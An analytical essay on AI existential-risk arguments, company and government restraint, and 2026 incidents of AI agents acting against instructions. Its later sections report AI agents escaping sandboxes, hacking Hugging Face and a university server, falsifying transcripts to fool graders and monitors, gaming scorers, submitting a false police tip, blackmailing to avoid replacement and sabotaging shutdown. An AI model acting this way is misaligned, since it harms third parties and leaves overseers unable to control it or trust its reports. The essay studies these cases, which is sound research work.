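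*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks this argument into premises and finds little evidence that talk of extinction attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, or focuses companies and politicians on the future. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the surge of investment. In 2024 California's governor signed laws against deepfakes but vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risk, the opposite of what the argument implies. An earlier study by Erich Grunewald found that interest in AI's present harms had held steady or grown as concern about extinction rose.

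Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but the distraction argument looks weak on this evidence. Swoboda and colleagues still accept that some distraction is possible. Their evidence also dates from before September 2026, when extinction dominated the news as it never had before.

Richards and colleagues also argue for giving extinction a lower priority by comparing the case for worrying about it to Pascal's wager, in which an infinitely bad outcome outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. They argue that people spend relatively little on preventing asteroid strikes because a strike is improbable.

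The comparison only works if the chance of extinction from AI is also very small. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an asteroid or comet would cause an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. Hubinger's estimate for AI is over 100,000 times higher. Even if his estimate were a thousand times too high, the risk from AI would still be 100 times the risk from asteroids, and over ten years instead of a hundred. A risk of that size is worth taking seriously without assuming infinite stakes. The disagreement is mainly over the probability, which arguments about distraction cannot settle.

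### Blaming people instead of machines

Another popular argument is that AI is dangerous only when combined with human failings such as greed, carelessness and gullibility. Its proponents conclude that nobody needs to spend much on studying machine takeovers, since there are good reasons to correct those failings anyway.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks depend on human failings, but reject the conclusion. If careless delegation to an AI counts as a human failing, so does nearly every decision that leads to an accident, and the claim becomes too broad to be useful. People also can't tell which kinds of carelessness matter until they know how an AI might escape control. Newport blames the summer's break-outs on OpenAI's recklessness, comparing its experiments to sending a fleet of untested self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one finishes the course. He is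 probably right, but OpenAI could avoid repeating the mistake only by studying what its agents did.

The argument is more useful as a reminder that AI could be dangerous even if a machine takeover is unlikely. Richards and colleagues worry about mass surveillance, manipulation and authoritarian governments. They also warn that an AI involved in launching nuclear weapons could kill millions, and think a flawed system is more likely to do this than a superintelligent one. Marcus called for a boycott of the leading AI companies the day before he dismissed the idea of extinction by 2030. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) accuses them of knowingly doing something "irreversible and incredibly dangerous" without the public's consent. Newport expects "cyber mayhem" and wants the government to intervene.

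These sceptics often want the same restrictions as the people they criticise. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) tells readers to be afraid and to regulate aggressively, and Marcus and Newport would presumably agree at least about regulation. The sceptics' doubts about an AI with goals of its own also don't rule out a ruler using an obedient AI to enslave people.

### Chances to stop

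The remaining argument is that a hostile superintelligence is possible but people would have many chances to stop it. Richards and colleagues give the most detailed version. They argue that AI depends on people to build its data centres, supply its electricity and chips, and make repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep them alive. It could do without them only if machines ran everything from mines to chip factories, and robotics is advancing much more slowly than software. Each step towards such an economy would give people a chance to reconsider, as would any plan to put AI in control of weapons.

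This is a good argument against sudden extinction in the near future, at least by an AI that plans ahead. It is less convincing over a longer period because, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, each step towards automation would be profitable for whoever took it. An AI that needed human workers would also have a reason only to keep them alive, not to treat them well. It might trade with them, as some economists expect, but it might also coerce them.

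Swoboda and colleagues think that most of these chances would disappear once a superintelligence existed. It could earn money on the financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to switch it off. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though he mainly meant misuse.

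But their reply partly assumes its conclusion. They define a superintelligence as far better than people at almost everything, including persuasion and hacking, and then infer that people could not stop it. Mueller, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that intelligence leads to power so easily. A system that was superhuman at programming but ordinary at deception might well make mistakes that people could catch.

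Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in the decision whether to build a superintelligence at all. Stopping in time would require developers to recognise a dangerous system before they finished it, and rivals to agree not to build one either. Neither is certain, since models have gained abilities their makers did not predict, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

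## Have developers and governments shown restraint?

If competition overrides caution, we would expect companies to make safety promises while these are easy to keep, then weaken them when a rival catches up or an important customer objects. If it doesn't, we would expect at least some developers to accept serious losses for the sake of safety, and to keep accepting them when others don't follow. In the race models, developers may also be unwilling to slow down alone but willing to do so together. Many people who build AI describe their position this way. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration.

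### Promises that gave way

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities exceeded what its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. TIME reported that under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the AI race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine that one company's commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly.

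OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised Preparedness Framework, the policy on tests and safeguards for dangerous abilities, lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first check that doing so did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce any such change. Two months earlier, Google had withdrawn a pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI.

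The incentive argument predicts all this, and the companies themselves gave competition as a reason. But a company can weaken its policy without acting recklessly, and one that meant to ignore its promises would not need to rewrite them. Anthropic's new policy also allowed for a delay if the company was ahead. The company did delay nine months later, when by most accounts it was ahead.

Meanwhile, the financial rewards for continuing AI development have become very large. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares on 19 November 2026 and ended the day valued at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Two days earlier, the chipmaker Nvidia had announced quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year before, according to Xinhua. The companies buying those chips need to earn back what they spend. Fudan University's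 *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had called for a slowdown in June, within days of reportedly filing for its share sale.

### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic did keep two limits on the use of its models when the US government tried to remove them. Its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no person involved. The Defense Department had awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. It said that it had no wish to do either of the things the terms ruled out, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations it could carry out.

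Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Amodei replied publicly that the company could not do so "in good conscience". President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had normally kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while the case went on.

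Anthropic's refusal is good evidence against the simplest version of the incentive argument. The contract was small for a company of its size, but the label threatened its business with every firm that supplies the military, and it still refused. The episode also shows how little one company's refusal can achieve, since the department had another supplier by that evening.

The dispute was over how the government could use AI, not how fast companies should develop it, so it is more relevant to domination by a ruler than to extinction. Amodei returned to the subject in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, warning that an army of autonomous drones could obey unlawful orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse.

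### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because researchers could not have learned much about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now learn from them. He believes even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

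He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators about the same access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, which would need government support because some forms of cooperation between competitors are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

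*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed on 30 November with an outline for a law. Developers would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to independent testing and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one. The outline's fifth principle is to pace the frontier as a whole.

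Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into greater capabilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had also paused model launches. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay, and that the company would extend it if necessary.

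Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a delay is real. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another thought that an employee would expose a fake pause. A third noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which would be strange if the pause were only for show. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if the company let them publish their findings.

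### How much time the delays buy

Even a genuine delay may achieve little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports a result from the group's model of how progress would speed up as AI takes over AI research. In the model, delaying pretraining by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because other research continues during the delay, so the company starts training with better methods and can make up most of the lost time.

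Waiting periods do better because they apply to every generation of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. The results are as follows:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
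|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Gould and Bostock explain that researchers waiting to use a new model would carry on with the best one already in use, which is only slightly worse. If each new model makes research 50% faster than the last, a company that waits 60 days still does the work that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses 20 days per generation rather than 60.

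Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. On these figures, the waiting period he wants in law would gain about a third of a year, and the one Anthropic has adopted about a tenth. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants frontier AI development to stop, had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he says he should have written 85 instead of 50.

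The estimates all come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also depend on the assumption that AI will soon do most AI research. If progress continued to come mainly from bigger training runs, a six-week delay would probably set progress back by closer to six weeks, and a waiting period would matter less. Lifland also generously assumes that the longer waiting period would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

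Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland can both be right, because six weeks may be a large part of a commercial lead but a tiny part of the many years that Lifland says alignment requires. A company's lead limits how long it can wait, and if its rivals carry on, they can pass it without the frontier slowing.

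Investors don't seem to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*. Share prices move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence against the views that markets punish every act of caution and that the delay was a great sacrifice.

### Whether the leader should set the pace

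In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), who studies political communication, objects that Amodei is asking the public to trust an industry to regulate itself on terms set by the company that is winning. Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to put off the share sale. Karpf also argues that each proposal would benefit Anthropic and could change as soon as it hindered the company.

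Karpf's more specific criticism concerns the embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites have no such power. They would also work alongside people who earn several times as much, and many would presumably apply for jobs at the company. Karpf expects something closer to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed.

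The best reply is that Amodei has asked for much more than self-regulation. In his June essay he called for an agency like the one that oversees American aviation. Independent testers would examine each powerful model for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, for loss of control, and for automated research that could worsen those risks. The government could block a model that failed. In the November essay he proposed extending this power to training and internal use. He also wrote, in passages that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas and that obeying the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits.

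That answers the charge of self-regulation better than the charge of self-interest, because rules that resemble Anthropic's existing practice would burden its rivals more than Anthropic itself. The waiting period is a partial exception, since it would most burden whoever has the best model. Until a law passes, Karpf is right about the evaluators, who depend on the company's continued consent.

Amodei says that a leading company can start a "race to the top", in which others copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading also speeds up the field, and that the strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, concludes that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence, towards a standard of safety that he considers far too low. One of StanislavKrym's readers replies that it would be a mistake for Anthropic to stop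 alone if AI is safer with Anthropic in front, which is the motive that Tan warned about.

Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and even then slowly.

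### Limits that would bind everyone

The companies have been more enthusiastic about joint restraint than about restraining themselves individually. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in September the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported Amodei's call within a day. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to all of them, had spoken against slowing down.

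On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise the limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

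OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing such a limit on perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Companies could also stay under the limit by shifting their effort to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Both companies favour a limit but don't yet agree on what to limit. Sharing the figures is still more cooperation than the simplest models of an AI race would predict.

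Governments have mostly preferred voluntary measures. By July 2024 President Biden had obtained safety commitments from 16 companies, according to a White House fact sheet (2024). He had also signed an executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. In May 2026 Trump cancelled the signing of a new order on reviewing frontier models because, Fortune reported, he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. He later signed a voluntary version. But his administration has also intervened forcefully, which suggests the government can stop a release when it wants to. Parekh writes that in June it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's.

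On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which owns xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". On the same day he backed a rapid expansion of data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

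The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed with Trump's AI task force to form internal monitoring teams and hire their auditors by the end of the month. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

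These measures could make companies more careful, and the signatories left open the possibility of making them law. But the accord does not limit how capable a model may become or how quickly. Each company also chooses its own auditor, an arrangement Karpf compares with Enron. There is even less restraint between countries. Amodei mentions that the White House has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is useful in an emergency but does not slow either country's AI development.

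### When earlier limits held

States have restrained profitable and military technologies before. In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers resisted for years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, which cut production. DuPont, the largest producer, could expect to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members later helped poorer ones with the costs. Production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. When factories in eastern China secretly kept using one of the gases in the 2010s, monitoring stations detected the emissions, which fell again after scientists published the finding.

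The ban on biological weapons had a worse start. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, partly because his advisers considered the weapons unreliable and the country already had nuclear ones. A 1972 treaty banned the weapons but did not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the real cause did not become public for over a decade.

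Nuclear testing falls between the two. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in 1958 without a treaty, and the Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1963 the three agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each could detect the others' tests from a distance. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so they left those legal. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 and has never come into force, but only North Korea carried out a test explosion in the 25 years after 1998. By then the established nuclear powers had data from hundreds of tests and could use computers to check that their weapons still worked.

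As with CFCs, restraint is made easier by the small number of companies involved. A handful build the most powerful AI systems, and they depend on very few chip suppliers. Otherwise the comparison is discouraging. DuPont could sell a different coolant, but AI companies have no substitute to offer customers who want capability. Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers did not value, while the American and Chinese governments both regard AI as central to their power. Inspectors could probably detect a large training run from its use of chips and electricity. But if Lifland's estimates are right, much of the progress comes from research that continues between such runs, which outsiders would find nearly as hard to check as the work of a Soviet laboratory.

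Governments agreed on the ozone treaty 13 years after the first warning. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, but joint cuts came only after scientists had reported the hole over Antarctica. Waiting for visible damage from AI could be disastrous if the first serious failure might be final, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. Smaller failures, if they come first, could lead governments to agree on limits, as the ozone hole did with CFCs.

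The 1963 treaty is the closest precedent for a short waiting period. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout, and its main signatories kept to it because they had to give up little that they valued. They then moved their tests underground, and the nuclear powers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

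## Do AI systems already act against their instructions?

In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to, and some wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their assigned tasks. This is the best documented case of AI systems acting outside their instructions, and probably the most serious.

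### Two months of warnings

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find a flaw in software and use it to break in. Each agent works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and passes by retrieving a piece of secret data called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards in its products, according to its technical report. Those safeguards include filters that block dangerous hacking, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. Most of the activity came from agents running on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and work in teams. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

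The agents had no direct internet connection, but they could install software through a shared internal server. On 8 May, during training, an agent whose task depended on files it couldn't reach tried to break into the server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, which was forbidden. At about that time, an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and the internet access.

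On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. Agents had already gained administrator-level control of the server, and on 4 July their heavy use crashed it. OpenAI took it offline, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for handling incidents had understood the significance of the message board. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

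### The attack on Hugging Face

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

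Once on the internet, agents found access keys that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July they combined these keys with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of its servers, copy four private collections of code and gain administrator-level access to parts of its network. They went from a single server to that level of access in less than 13 hours. The attack did not reach OpenAI customers' data.

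Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer checking whether its data was safe. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents might be responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack, when it was investigating a separate alarm. That alarm had gone off because agents were taking over some of OpenAI's own systems. Some of those agents ran on a different model and had used keys that earlier agents left behind. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model.

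### Cheating on an exam that nobody was marking that way

OpenAI says the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that within four hours they developed a universal cheat that let them work out the correct flag for any task without hacking the target. But they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool it. They apparently attacked another company to get around this check, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set one up.

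The agents were well organised. One sent out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods, and agents developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a plan. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to get information for the others. But one agent judged another's activity to be malicious and decided not to take part, according to its reasoning in LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*.

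The two reports also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see, and that it found little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers. METR found that agents could make a transcript show one command while they ran another. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such substitutions, all on a small scale. Both findings could be true if OpenAI's monitors rely on a separate record. METR's finding is still worrying, because transcripts are investigators' main evidence.

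METR's independence had limits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study, which excluded the warnings during training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says the report mentions any removal that was important to the conclusions. One reader on LessWrong wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash.

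### What the training rewarded

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that it had rewarded similar behaviour. It had asked one agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to where the original was stored, copied it and received a positive reward. Another agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the machine to change the time and was also rewarded. In one of the training runs that produced the research model, agents probed their surroundings increasingly often. Unauthorised messages did not become much more common, but serious ones, such as those sharing data with other agents, increased sharply.

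Impossible tasks made this worse. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) supports the view that rewarding cheating can cause this sort of behaviour. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 80 real training environments where cheating was possible. In simulations the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. It also gave advice on building biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The researchers had deliberately concentrated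 bad environments, so the experiment does not show what ordinary training usually does. The result fits an earlier one, reported in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, in which a model trained on real coding tasks began hiding its intentions and sabotaging safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do either.

The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found that the software and standing instructions in its products can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the same reduction had applied to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and they would have had far fewer others to learn from.

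### Claude on real websites

In a September assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models reached the internet after it had told them they had no access. A fault in a partner's test had left the connection open, so the models did not have to break out. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

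Anthropic now attributes Mythos 5's actions to recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic at first accepted that it believed this. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test that misled the model. Anthropic then restarted the model from points in the transcript after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the internet was real made little difference to what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

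Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of milder cases. Claude exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on what it could fetch. In one case, it could not reach a tool on a university's website, so it found a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that most of the cases were "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping.

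Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip through a Philadelphia police page appealing for information about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. It wrote that it had seen someone matching the description nearby, though the page gave no description. The police site marked the tip as spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. Submitting the tip was plainly wrong, but it is a less clear case of disobedience than another model's avoidance of a fee. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, more than two months later.

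The October report gives examples of such behaviour but no rate, and two other figures show how much a rate would depend on the circumstances. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of a British government hacking test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual hacking safeguards were off. When Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from its own training and testing, it found only the four incidents of that severity. Most of those runs probably offered no chance to attack anyone, so the low figure does not show that models usually avoid such actions when they have the chance. Neither figure measures behaviour in ordinary customer use. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root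 cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

### Experiments on blackmail and shutdown

Researchers have also tried to provoke deception and resistance to shutdown. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 access to a fictional company's emails, which suggested that the company would shut the model down and that an executive was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. The Jerusalem Post puts the rate of blackmail and similar misconduct at up to 96%. Models from other companies behaved in much the same way.

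The obvious criticism is that the experiment invited blackmail. The researchers had left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and had put a scandal where the model was sure to find it. A model trained on a great deal of fiction might simply continue the story in the expected way. Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This difference is only weak evidence against the criticism, because what a model writes about its situation is not a reliable guide to what it has worked out, as the Mythos 5 incident showed.

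Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic later traced the blackmail to online text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive. Anthropic says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. That may be true of this scenario, but in later case studies Anthropic still describes agents altering records and hiding a change to code.

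Palisade Research, which studies whether people can keep control of AI, ran the best-known shutdown experiment in 2025. It gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, the model still sabotaged it in 7 of 100. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority over the problems. Most of the sabotage in the original experiment therefore seems to have come from conflicting instructions rather than any drive to survive.

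### Seeking power or finishing the task

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of METR's investigators calls the attack a major warning shot, and perhaps the last. The agents gathered credentials, took over machines, recruited one another and tried to falsify the record, much as instrumental convergence would predict. One agent handed its research to a successor so the project could outlast any single agent. OpenAI and Anthropic give less alarming explanations. OpenAI blames a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents.

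These explanations are more compatible than they seem. In Bostrom's argument, an agent may seek power because it would help with a task, even if the agent doesn't value power for its own sake. That describes the July agents quite well. The disagreement is over whether such systems have, or will develop, aims that outlast the task.

If over-eagerness explains all the misbehaviour, agents should misbehave mostly on tasks they cannot complete honestly, and less often when developers set clear limits and stop rewarding cheating. More capable models would have less reason to cheat because they could complete more tasks properly, though any lapse could do more damage. If the systems are starting to seek power more generally, more capable ones should gain access that their tasks don't require, keep it for later, and behave best when they expect someone to be watching.

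The evidence so far mostly favours over-eagerness as the explanation. The message board was mainly about the unsolved tasks, and clearer instructions greatly reduced both the attacks on infrastructure and the resistance to shutdown. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

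The improvement in the newer models is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that had become better at recognising tests would show the same improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This shows that its answers depended on who it had been told was watching, though it doesn't prove that the model had a hidden aim.

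Reading a model's reasoning may not settle the question either. OpenAI now examines its agents' reasoning much more closely, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). When Anthropic tested similar monitors on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

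### Inherited aims and hurried work

These cases give the lineage argument only limited support. Nobody at OpenAI wanted to raid Hugging Face, and the agents showed no sign of pursuing profit or conquest. They took the pursuit of a high score from their makers, which fits the narrower claim that crude numerical aims are easier to pass on than good judgement. If Anthropic is right about the origin of the blackmail, it came from people's stories about dangerous machines rather than from the habits of companies. Further training apparently removed the behaviour, so a trait that a model picks up from its makers' culture need not be permanent.

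The incentive argument is stronger. By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them, and its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about faulty ones. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests two days after taking a compromised server offline. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to keep going, though neither blames competition for these decisions, and people in any busy organisation can misjudge a warning. OpenAI also calls persistence in its models crucial for complex tasks, so developers are unlikely to give it up just because it makes cheating worse.

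Anthropic sometimes chose caution over speed before the summer's incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of cheating. In April it froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and found faults in over 10% of the environments. These measures did not prevent the incidents, but they are evidence against the claim that competitive pressure always overrides caution.

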